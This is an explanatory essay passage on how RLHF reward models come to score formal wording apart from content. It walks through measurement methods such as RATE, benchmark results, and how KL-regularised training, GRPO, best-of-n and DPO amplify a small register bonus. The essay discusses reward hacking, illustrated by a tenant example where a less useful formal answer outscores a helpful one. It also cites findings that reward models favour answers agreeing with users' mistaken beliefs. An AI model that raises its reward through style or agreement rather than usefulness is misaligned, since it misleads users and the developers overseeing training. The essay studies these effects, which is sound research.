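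Length shows a similar pattern. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which raters chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets. Although this imbalance was mild, reward models trained on such data showed a strong correlation between length and reward. The paper attributes the defect to both the data, in which surface cues do predict the choice, and a learning process that exploits those cues and may exaggerate them.

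Developers usually build a reward model by adding a new scoring layer to a language model that has already been fine-tuned. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward model may inherit and amplify irrelevant signals in the language model's internal representation of the text. Register may be one of them. A language model has to keep track of register to continue a text in the same style, so formality may be easier for the new layer to use than factual accuracy.

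### Why the comparisons can't reveal the cause

In the noisy-quality example, the raters cared only about quality. A second group might judge quality by the same noisy signal as the model and also like formal wording, giving the signal and formality weights in the ratio 3 to 2, as in the table when v is 1. With the right amount of randomness in this second group's choices, both groups would choose the formal answer equally often for any given difference in signal and formality. They would produce the same data, so developers would end up with the same reward model.

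To tell the groups apart, a researcher would have to show the raters pairs that differ only in register, because more of the original comparisons would not reveal the difference. The unbiased raters would split evenly on these pairs, while the others would favor the formal version.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many reward functions fit the same comparisons, no matter how many are collected, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Even in the best case, comparisons determine the reward only up to an added amount that depends on the prompt.

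In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue that the data must also give every combination of relevant features some chance of appearing if a reward model is to generalize reliably without further assumptions. Formality is one of their examples of how this can fail. Language models tend to answer work-related questions formally, so raters almost never see a casual answer to a professional question.

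Suppose a dataset contains both formal and casual cooking tips, but only formal letters to landlords. One possible reward function adds 0.2 points for formal wording everywhere. Another adds 0.2 points to formal cooking tips but subtracts a full point from formal letters. Both fit the data equally well, because every letter in the dataset loses the same point and the differences between letters don't change. The functions rank letters differently only when one of the letters is casual. The first would score a casual letter 0.2 points below an otherwise equal formal one, and the second would score it a full point above. Which function the model learns therefore depends on its starting point and on how developers trained it.

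### Who wrote the answers, and who judged them

Formality may correlate with quality because of which language models wrote the answers. The two answers in a pair can come from different models, as they do on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a stronger model beats a weaker one 70% of the time, regardless of the register either uses. The stronger model writes formally in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 40%. When exactly one answer in a pair is formal, the stronger model wrote it six times out of seven. Raters therefore choose the formal answer in 64% of these pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.59, even though register had no effect on their choices.

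Formality helps the reward model recognize the stronger model's answers only if the reward model can't identify everything that makes them better. Comparing two answers from the same model would remove this link, but that model's more formal answers could still be the more careful ones.

A reward model can also learn a misleading pattern when the people who write the prompts judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a chatbot whose users include medical experts. Experts ask specialized questions, get answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. Untrained users would probably dislike such answers but rarely receive them, so the data contains few of their ratings of jargon. A model trained on everyone's choices could learn to score jargon highly in general. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between who asks and who judges, but raters' tastes would still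 differ.

Combining datasets averages these differences. The contrast between PRISM and Reddit suggests that raters in different collections can have opposite tastes. Suppose raters in one dataset choose the formal answer 65% of the time and those in another choose it 35% of the time. Separate reward models trained on each would have gaps of 0.62 and −0.62. If a single model has no information about which dataset a prompt came from, training it on an equal mixture gives a gap of zero, which suits neither group. With three times as many comparisons from the first dataset, the gap is 0.30, and the model gives formal answers a bonus even for people who prefer casual ones. A developer could therefore change the sign of the bias just by adding data.

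The average also ignores how strong each rater's preference is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that averaging over hidden differences between raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. If 60% of raters slightly prefer formal instructions and the other 40% can't follow them at all, formal instructions still get a positive gap of 0.41.

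A reward model may not use the prompt to determine which register suits, even when the prompt makes this clear. Its final layer applies the same weights to every text, so if the representation encodes formality the same way for a legal letter and a cooking tip, both get the same bonus. To score them differently, the model needs a feature that also depends on the prompt, such as one that encodes formality only when the request calls for it.

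Training may do little to develop such a feature if the exceptions are rare. Suppose 90% of comparisons involve work-related requests, where raters choose the formal answer 60% of the time, and 10% involve cooking, where they choose it 40% of the time. A single bonus fitted to all the comparisons raises the formal answer's reward by 0.32 and predicts that it wins 58% of the time. That is nearly right for the work-related requests, so the average loss is only slightly higher than it could be. For cooking, the model still scores the formal answer higher, although raters usually choose the other one.

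## Do trained reward models score wording apart from content?

Trained reward models often give different scores to two answers with the same content and different wording. There is good evidence of this for length, lists and expressions of doubt. There is much less for formality, and most of it concerns related features such as jargon, prestigious wording and dialect.

Preference data can't show whether a trained reward model scores wording apart from content, so researchers give the model counterfactual pairs of responses and measure the difference in reward. The hard part is making pairs that differ in only one feature.

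### Why RATE rewrites an answer twice

The obvious method, asking a language model to make a casual answer formal and change nothing else, does not isolate formality because language models also correct typos and smooth out clumsy sentences. The rewrite therefore differs from the original in polish as well as register, and either could explain a reward gap.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, get around this by rewriting the rewrite. Applied to formality, their method would have a language model turn a casual answer into a formal one, then turn the formal one back into a casual one. The original drops out of the comparison:

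reward gap = score of the formal rewrite − score of the casual version made from it

The language model has now polished both versions, so the effect of that polish cancels out when their scores are compared. For an answer that starts out formal, the rewriting goes in the opposite direction. The average score difference over many answers estimates how much formality itself changes the score.

Suppose the casual pasta answer scores 1.0, its formal rewrite 1.8, and a casual version made from that rewrite 1.5. Comparing the original with the formal rewrite gives a gap of 0.8. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives a gap of 0.3, because the other 0.5 came from polish added by rewriting.

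Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how much an opening vowel affects a film review's score. The true effect should be close to zero, but they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and estimates an effect of zero.

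The correction also matters for real reward models. A simpler method than RATE is to take the average score of answers that have a feature and subtract the average score of those that lack it. On several leading reward models of the time, this gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model designed to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. Its length bias had fallen less than the simpler method suggested, and it may have started to penalize complex answers.

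RATE assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature under study. The first assumption is doubtful for formality. A request for formal wording may bring in extra context, as it did in some of Pavlick and Tetreault's human rewrites, while a request for casual wording may bring in slang or jokes, and these changes would not cancel. Reber and colleagues tested complexity, which is related to formality, but not formality itself.

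### Jargon compared with length, lists, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to study five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They prepared 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. Those for flattery expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and those for vagueness were about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then the two rewrites.

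Four reward models, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the pairs. Their developers had trained all four on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Three people also judged each pair. The researchers did this themselves for vagueness, because the questions needed specialist knowledge, and paid raters in the United States and Britain did it for the other features.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

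skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of raters choose different versions

Skew can reveal no problem even when miscalibration is high. For example, if the reward model and the raters each choose the jargon version in 20 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, their rates match even though they disagree on 40 pairs.

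| Feature | Reward models chose it (skew) | Raters chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than raters | about 50% | 40.6% |

The figure for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4% across the five features. Structure has the highest skew but the lowest miscalibration because the raters preferred lists about as much as the reward models did, so a strong preference in a reward model is not an error in itself.

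The reward models scored the jargon version higher in 47.5% of pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so there is no sign that they favored jargon overall. Raters clearly disliked it, choosing the jargon version in only 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models did not reproduce that dislike. If the two sets of choices had been unrelated, they would have differed in 48.5% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They actually differed in more than 50%, so the scores were no guide to which jargon-filled answers people would accept.

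Some of this disagreement comes from the raters. Their agreement rate on jargon was 77.3%, on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. So they were unanimous on only about a third of the pairs, and replacing one rater could have reversed many of the other results.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choices made by reward models and human raters. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the raters. Responses with more of a feature tended to score higher but get slightly fewer human votes. These averages combine jargon with lists and other features, so neither is an estimate for jargon alone.

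### Why raters liked jargon less once it was isolated

Raters slightly favored jargon in the Skywork training data (54.4%), but those who judged the rewritten pairs chose it only 20.9% of the time. If the first group had liked jargon for its own sake, the second group should have favored it too. More likely, jargon in the training data accompanied something raters did want, such as accurate detail, and the rewrites removed that advantage. A reward model trained on the original choices could still reward jargon, which would help explain why its scores don't reflect the raters' dislike of it.

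This fits the account in which raters judge quality and the reward model uses wording to predict it. It isn't proof, because the people and the questions were also different. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable. Their raters had to justify each choice in writing, so they had less chance to go by a first impression.

The rewrites were also rather extreme. For the jargon version, GPT-4o was instructed to use wording suited to technically proficient readers, and for the plain version, language that non-experts could understand. Unlike the instructions for length, neither instruction included a requirement to leave everything else unchanged. In one example, a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure becomes a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Few people who ask a one-line question about exercise would want that answer,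 but many might accept "cardiovascular" in place of "heart".

The rewrites also provide little evidence about casual wording. The two exercise sentences have F-scores of about 72 and 83, so even the plain version is far from casual, though the F-score is only a rough guide for single sentences.

### Length, doubt and agreement in newer reward models

Not every reward model prefers longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including one at the top of a standard leaderboard, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A reward model that ignores length should choose each correct version over the wrong answer equally often. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several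 newer ones chose it less often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, which Fein and colleagues argue can create the opposite bias.

A developer who tries to remove a formality bonus could overshoot in the same way. For the same reason, an effect found in one reward model may not appear in another, or may even run in the opposite direction.

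Reward models penalized expressions of doubt more consistently. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favored the direct one. Formal writing often contains hedges, so a more formal rewrite could lose points for doubt while gaining them for register. An experiment on formality would have to keep the level of confidence fixed.

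Whether reward models favor flattery depends on how researchers define it. In the data from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models rewarded an agreeable tone no more than people did. But when Fein and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the models favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Testing only for a polite or agreeable tone would miss this problem.

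### Direct evidence on formal wording

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing formality directly. They trained a language model to compare a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and propose which features earned the higher score, without starting from a list of features. A second language model then tested each proposal by adding the feature to the low-scoring answer and removing it from the high-scoring one. A proposal passed if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

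This two-way test gives some of the protection that RATE does. If rewriting always adds polish, and polish always raises the score, then removing a feature would also tend to raise the score, and the proposal would fail the test.

He and colleagues looked for biases in 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept only the proposed biases that passed the test and came from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with human raters. They then used another language model to group these into six biases. One, which they call "polished prestige style", is more formal, refined or technical language that makes similar content seem more expert. Their example changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%".

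This suggests that at least one reward model scores formal wording higher, but He and colleagues do not report an average effect for this bias, so its size is unclear. Their definition also combines formality with technical language and polish. The example changes more than register, since the formal version has nine words instead of six and replaces "can" with "may".

Some of the discoveries may also be due to chance. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of all proposals would pass both halves of the test. In a separate evaluation on the same reward model, 43% to 45% passed. That is well above chance, but low enough that some of the passes could be false positives, especially with only 50 pairs.

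When He and colleagues summarized the same reward model's behavior on 100 pairs, they found that it also rewarded friendly, conversational framing. The two findings are compatible, since an answer can be both polished and friendly, but they don't fit a bonus that rises steadily with formality.

One of their illustrations tests casual wording, this time with a reward model called FsfairX. A user asks what color results from mixing red and blue. One answer is tidy and uses short lists, while the other covers much the same facts in a chatty style, with "you know", "like" and a closing "Kind of interesting how that works, right?" The tidy answer scored −0.66 and the chatty one −1.80. Rewriting the chatty answer in concise, direct wording raised its score by 0.48 points, and adding filler to the tidy one lowered its score by 1.20. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the version without filler would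 win 62% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, and filler makes an answer longer as well as more casual, so a short casual answer like the one about pasta might not score any lower.

Chatbots that grade students' work provide some indirect evidence. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two language models penalized informal language more than any other style tested, in mathematics and programming as well as essays, even when the instructions told them not to. The paper hypothesizes that such models associate informality with poor work because they learn mostly from books, articles and other formal texts. A reward model built on such a language model could start with the same association before it is trained on human comparisons, but grading an exam is a different task from scoring a chatbot's answer.

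### Why a penalty for dialect is not a penalty for informality

Mire and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared reward model scores for paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, the variety that American schools and newspapers treat as standard. People wrote some of the African American Language versions, and machine translation produced the others. The reward models often scored these versions lower, and their accuracy in predicting human preferences was about four percentage points lower on them on average. They also tended to favor replies in White Mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

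This should not be counted as evidence of a formality bonus. African American Language is a dialect shared by a community of speakers, whereas formality is a matter of register, which changes with the situation. The dialect has its own grammar. In "she be working", for example, "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that she usually works, not that she is working now. Speakers use the dialect in sermons and speeches as well as in text messages.

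A reward model may still confuse dialect with informality. If nonstandard grammar in its training data appears mostly in casual posts, the model could lower the score of a formal speech in African American Language because it seems informal. It could also penalize the dialect directly, or score it unreliably because it has seen too little of it. To separate these explanations, researchers could write each answer in both dialects, with a formal and a casual version in each. The dialect penalty should shrink between the casual versions if the model confuses dialect with informality, but stay about the same if it penalizes the dialect directly.

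Removing a reward model's bonus for formal wording would not necessarily help speakers of African American Language. The model might do well on a formality test and still penalize their dialect.

### The styles of particular language models

Language models have recognizable styles, and register may be part of them. Fein and colleagues tested whether rewards depend on which language model an answer sounds like. They took 4,800 answers to real users' questions, written by 24 language models. For each of ten open language models, they calculated how probable that model found each text, adjusted for the text's length, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

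typicality for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other models

A positive value means the text is more typical of model m than of the others. The subtraction is needed because a plain, predictable sentence is probable under every model.

All five reward models' scores correlated with these values. The average strength was only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the style of some individual language models, positive for some and negative for others. Squaring the correlations suggests that, on average, style accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in how the reward models rank answers, rising to 4% to 16% for the language models with the strongest correlations.

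These figures are weaker evidence than counterfactual pairs because content was not held fixed. If one family of language models writes better answers, its style will correlate with higher rewards even when the reward model judges only content. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that style and content are entangled here. They also did not measure formality, so it may explain some of the effect or none of it. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a reward model can learn to recognize the kind of model that tends to win, as in the example of a stronger model that happens to write formally.

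### When style and correctness conflict

A bonus for style does the most harm when it makes a wrong answer score higher than a right one. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests for this by varying length and layout. According to Wang and colleagues, it contains right and wrong answers to questions about coding, mathematics, safety and general conversation, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer does.

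A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on the easy and hard comparisons, while one that scored only style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. When the benchmark appeared, leading reward models averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models before trying to repair them. They built a second test from Chatbot Arena votes, using pairs in which style conflicts with the voters' choice.

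| Reward model | Hard comparisons in RM-Bench | Chatbot Arena votes that conflict with style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |
| **Average** | **52.5%** | **32.8%** |

On average, these models are close to guessing on the hard comparisons. None has more than about 8 billion parameters and some are a few years old, so the best current reward models may do considerably better. The Chatbot Arena figures look worse partly because Liu and colleagues chose difficult pairs, so they don't represent accuracy on ordinary votes. The model with the best result on RM-Bench has one of the worst on the Arena votes, so success on one style test is a poor guide to success on another. A model that scores well for length and layout may therefore not be neutral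 about formality, which neither test isolates.

### Do scores follow the register the user asked for?

All these tests measure whether a reward model prefers certain wording regardless of the request. But the tenant writing to a landlord needs formal wording and the cook doesn't, so a good reward model should score formality differently depending on the prompt.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two trained reward models and four general chatbots acting as judges on answers that varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Without any information about the user, these systems tended to favor long and confident answers. The researchers then described a user's values and preferred style and tested whether the systems chose the answer that suited this user. The best systems were right just under 75% of the time when they received the full description, but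 over 99% of the time with only the relevant part. This suggests that the best systems could follow a stated preference but often failed to pick it out from other details.

For each task in the *RMGAP* benchmark (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. Each task also has four versions of the prompt, each of which suits a different answer. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse and highly formal answer, while a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop suits a casual and wordy one.

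This design makes a fixed preference easy to detect. If a reward model always scores the most formal answer highest, whatever the prompt, it will be right for exactly one prompt in four. In comparisons between two answers, it will be right exactly half the time, because each answer in a pair is the better one for one of the two matching prompts.

The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested chose the right answer out of four 49% of the time, and the better of two answers 70% of the time. It clearly used the prompt, but a model that followed the request in about a third of cases and used a fixed ranking in the rest would do about as well on the four-way choice. Two language models trained with DPO, which can also serve as reward models, scored 30% and 31% on the four-way choice, barely better than a fixed ranking.

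Because the four answers differ in several ways, these results don't show how often formality caused a mistake. A reward model could choose the wrong answer for the teenagers because it favors formal wording, or because it favors short answers and the casual one is long.

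## How can a policy raise its reward by changing register alone?

A reward model would learn a small reward gap, 0.18, from raters who chose the formal version of an answer 54.4% of the time, as in the earlier example based on jargon. Yet a policy trained against that reward model may end up writing formally almost every time. When only the formality of its answers changes, the policy has undergone a register shift, which raises the reward without helping the reader.

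### The formula for the trained policy

Suppose a policy gives answer y to a prompt with probability π(y), and the model it started from gave the same answer with probability π₀(y). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − beta × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where both averages run over the answers that the policy writes. Lambert derives the best policy in a few steps. Dividing everything by beta doesn't change which policy is best. The reward term then becomes r(y)/beta, which is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/beta), so the two terms combine into one:

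− average of ln[ π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)) ]

The products π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities and only adds a constant to the objective. What remains is minus the KL divergence between the policy and these new probabilities. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The best policy is therefore

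π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare a formal version of an answer with a casual one:

odds of the formal version after training = odds before training × exp(gap/beta)

The gap is inside an exponential, so linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

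Suppose the starting model writes formally 30% of the time. With the gap of 0.18 (0.176 before rounding), the formula gives these results:

| Beta | Odds of a formal answer multiplied by | Formal answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 34 | 94% |
| 0.02 | about 6,800 | over 99.9% |

When beta is 1, the multiplier equals the raters' odds of choosing the formal version, 54.4 to 45.6. When beta is 0.1, it is those odds raised to the tenth power. A small beta can therefore turn a slight preference in the data into near-universal formal wording.

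A very small beta isn't unusual. Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But the effect of beta depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. The table applies when the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale and the training algorithm doesn't rescale them.

Even a bias that few raters share can have a visible effect. In the hypothetical case from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, where stress influences a fifth of the comparisons, the reward gap is only 0.12. At a beta of 0.1, that gap would raise the share of formal answers from 30% to 59%.

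Standard training doesn't aim to make a policy write formally about as often as raters prefer formal wording. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that split raters 51% to 49%. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the majority's answer every time. The penalty prevents this, but it pulls the policy towards the starting model's answer frequencies, which needn't match the raters' preferences either. The mismatch remains even if the reward model represents those preferences perfectly.

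### What the calculation assumes

The percentages in the table still hold for answers that don't come in matched pairs, if content scores vary in the same way among formal and casual answers and every formal answer gets the same bonus.

Shapira and colleagues show that when optimization is strong, a few very high-scoring answers in one register can reverse the direction in which the policy shifts. Suppose every casual answer scores 0, while 95% of formal answers score −0.1 and the other 5% score 1. Formal answers then score slightly lower on average. At a beta of 1, their share stays at about 30%. At a beta of 0.1, where optimization is stronger, it rises to almost 100% because the policy mostly produces the formal answers that score 1. A developer who measured only the gap in average scores would expect the policy to become more casual.

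The formula also describes the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. A language model may be unable to represent that policy, and developers may stop training long before reaching it, often because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from familiar answers. The percentages therefore show which way the reward pushes the policy, but they don't predict how far a given training run will go.

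Some algorithms strengthen the push toward formal wording by rescaling the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of ten answers with identical content are formal, each formal answer gets +1.53 after rescaling and each casual one gets −0.65, whether the original gap was 0.18 or 0.0018. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per group, the rescaled rewards depend only on which answer scored higher.

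If the answers also differ in content, the standard deviation is larger and the formality bonus counts for less. With a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.18 stays at about 0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates a formality bonus most on prompts where the answers are nearly alike. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same problem with random errors in the reward. Its experiments did not measure register, but with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers.

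### Best-of-n needs no training

Best-of-n sampling can make answers more formal without changing the language model. Suppose that 30% of the model's answers are formal and that the candidates tie on content. A reward model that favors formal wording then ranks a formal answer first whenever there is one. The chance that all four candidates in best-of-4 are casual is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the user gets a formal answer 76% of the time. With 16 candidates, the user gets a formal answer 99.7% of the time.

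Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the gap doesn't matter, and a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is ideal. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the differences, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate model can do worse there than a less accurate one.

Variation in content scores reduces the shift toward formal answers more in best-of-n than in the formula for the trained policy. If content scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, best-of-4 with a gap of 0.18 returns a formal answer about 65% of the time. If the standard deviation is one point, it does so only 34% of the time, barely above the starting 30%.

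Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of such shifts, using agreement with a user's mistaken belief rather than formality. For each prompt, they compared the reward model's scores for 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Drawing more candidates made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on those prompts and less likely to on the others.

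Best-of-n also shows that register can shift without the policy intending anything. The language model is unchanged, and the extra formality comes entirely from selecting among its answers. Reinforcement learning does change the model, but only by making high-scoring answers more probable. The formula contains starting probabilities, rewards and beta, but no term for a goal or for knowledge of the reward model.

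Rejection sampling can also make the effect of selection last, because developers fine-tune the language model on the answers that the reward model ranked highest. If the model learns to reproduce the results of best-of-4 exactly, 76% of its answers are formal after one round and 99.7% after a second. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. With ten tied candidates, a single round would reach 97%.

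### When the worse answer wins

Suppose a tenant asks whether to withhold rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. A casual answer warns that the tenant should give written notice first, while a formal answer leaves this out. If the reward model adds 0.10 points for the warning and 0.18 for formal wording, the formal answer scores 0.08 points higher, and best-of-n returns it even though it is less useful. Raising the score without achieving the intended quality is called reward hacking.

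Training has a similar effect. If the model starts by giving the formal answer 30% of the time and the casual one 70%, training with a beta of 0.05 raises the formal answer's share to about two-thirds. Without the formality bonus, the same training would have cut it to about 5%. The reward model added reward for the warning, but it added more for formal wording.

### Why register is an easy route to reward

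A policy could also raise its reward by giving better answers, but that is often harder. Most language models can already write formally, so they regularly produce formal answers during training that the algorithm can reinforce, but they may never produce a correct solution to a difficult problem.

The KL penalty makes this difference larger. If 30% of a model's answers are formal, making all of them formal adds ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 units, of KL divergence. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.12 points of reward per answer. If a valuable piece of advice appears in one answer in a thousand, the penalty for including it every time is ln(1,000) × 0.1, or 0.69 points, nearly six times as much. Best-of-4 sampling would produce the advice only 0.4% of the time.

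Formal wording also works on nearly every prompt. Learning that stirring stops pasta from sticking doesn't help with a question about boilers, but a habit of writing "prior to" instead of "before" can raise the score on both. On a single prompt, differences in content may hide a formality bonus of 0.18 points. If these differences average zero and have a standard deviation of one point, their average over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03, so the bonus is easy to detect. An improvement in content raises scores across many prompts only if it comes from a general skill, such as checking a calculation.

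Research on how models forget earlier skills offers indirect support. Lambert describes a finding, called RL's Razor, that among the many ways to do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. A change of register is often close in this sense, though less so for a model that almost never writes formally. The experiments behind the finding did not test register.

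### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but this doesn't remove the problem. DPO is based on the same formula, rearranged so that the policy's own probabilities define a reward:

reward(y) = beta × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy to fit the raters' choices. The same 54.4% preference again gives a reward gap of 0.18, so fitting it multiplies the odds of a formal answer by exp(0.18/beta), as in reinforcement learning. In theory, a policy that starts with 30% formal answers also reaches 71% at a beta of 0.1.

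Reinforcement learning and basic DPO can differ in practice because they learn from different answers. Reinforcement learning scores new answers from the policy as it changes, so a formality bonus continues to affect the scores throughout training. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers from other models. If the two answers in a pair seldom differ in register, the data provide little information about which register is preferred.

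Chosen and rejected answers may also differ in register for reasons unrelated to human taste. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the larger model writes more formally, DPO will reward formality even though no person expressed a preference for it.

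DPO can also have side effects that its formula doesn't predict. It widens the probability gap between chosen and rejected answers, but often makes both less likely, with the rejected one falling further. Some of the lost probability may then go to answers that weren't in the data, and the comparisons don't determine the register of those answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work that found overly long answers after training both with and without a reward model, so leaving out the reward model is not enough to prevent a bias in style.

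Raters may favor formal wording because it is typical rather than because it is formal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. To separate this preference from accuracy, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and found that the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. They show that when answers are equally useful, this preference acts as a tiebreaker and makes the policy's most common kind of answer even more common. It would strengthen a shift towards formality if formal answers were already more typical, and counteract it if casual answers were.

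### What limits the shift

A prompt that clearly calls for one register leaves less room for change. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to the share of starting answers with a feature times the share without it, so it vanishes as either share approaches zero. If someone asks for a text message to a friend and the starting model writes it formally 1% of the time, the gap of 0.18 raises that share to only 6% at a beta of 0.1. Strong enough optimization overcomes this protection, raising the share to 26% at a beta of 0.05 and 99% at 0.02.

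A reward model that takes the request into account can make the policy more formal on some requests and less formal on others. If it subtracts 0.18 points for formal wording in cooking tips, training at a beta of 0.1 lowers the share of formal tips from 30% to 7%. Formal letters to landlords can still get a bonus. The adjustment changes the policy only if it differs between formal and casual answers to the same request, so adding a point to every answer to a legal question has no effect.

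Developers can also strengthen the KL penalty, but it limits all changes to the policy, including good ones. Keeping the share of formal answers at 35% or below would require a beta of about 0.77. Training would then multiply the odds of choosing an answer whose content is a full point better over a worse one by only 3.7, compared with about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1. *ARMOR* (2026) found a similar trade-off in experiments on reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a KL penalty kept training stable only by holding the policy so close to its starting point that it could not explore enough to improve.

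The KL penalty also doesn't remove the cause of the shift. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure towards a single kind of outcome, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. If the reward model still scores formal wording higher, lowering beta later will increase the shift again.

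## Have trained models become more formal to gain reward?

Experiments have shown that a language model will adopt a style because it scores well, at least for formatting and forceful argument. There is much less evidence that this has made released chatbots more formal. Several recent chatbots are less formal than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, although language models still tend to make people's writing more formal when they edit it.

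To show that reward changed how formally a model writes, a researcher has to change the reward, keep the rest of the training the same and check whether the model's formality changes. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial chatbot. They can only compare finished models, which may also differ in their pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and system prompts.

### Planting a preference in a reward model

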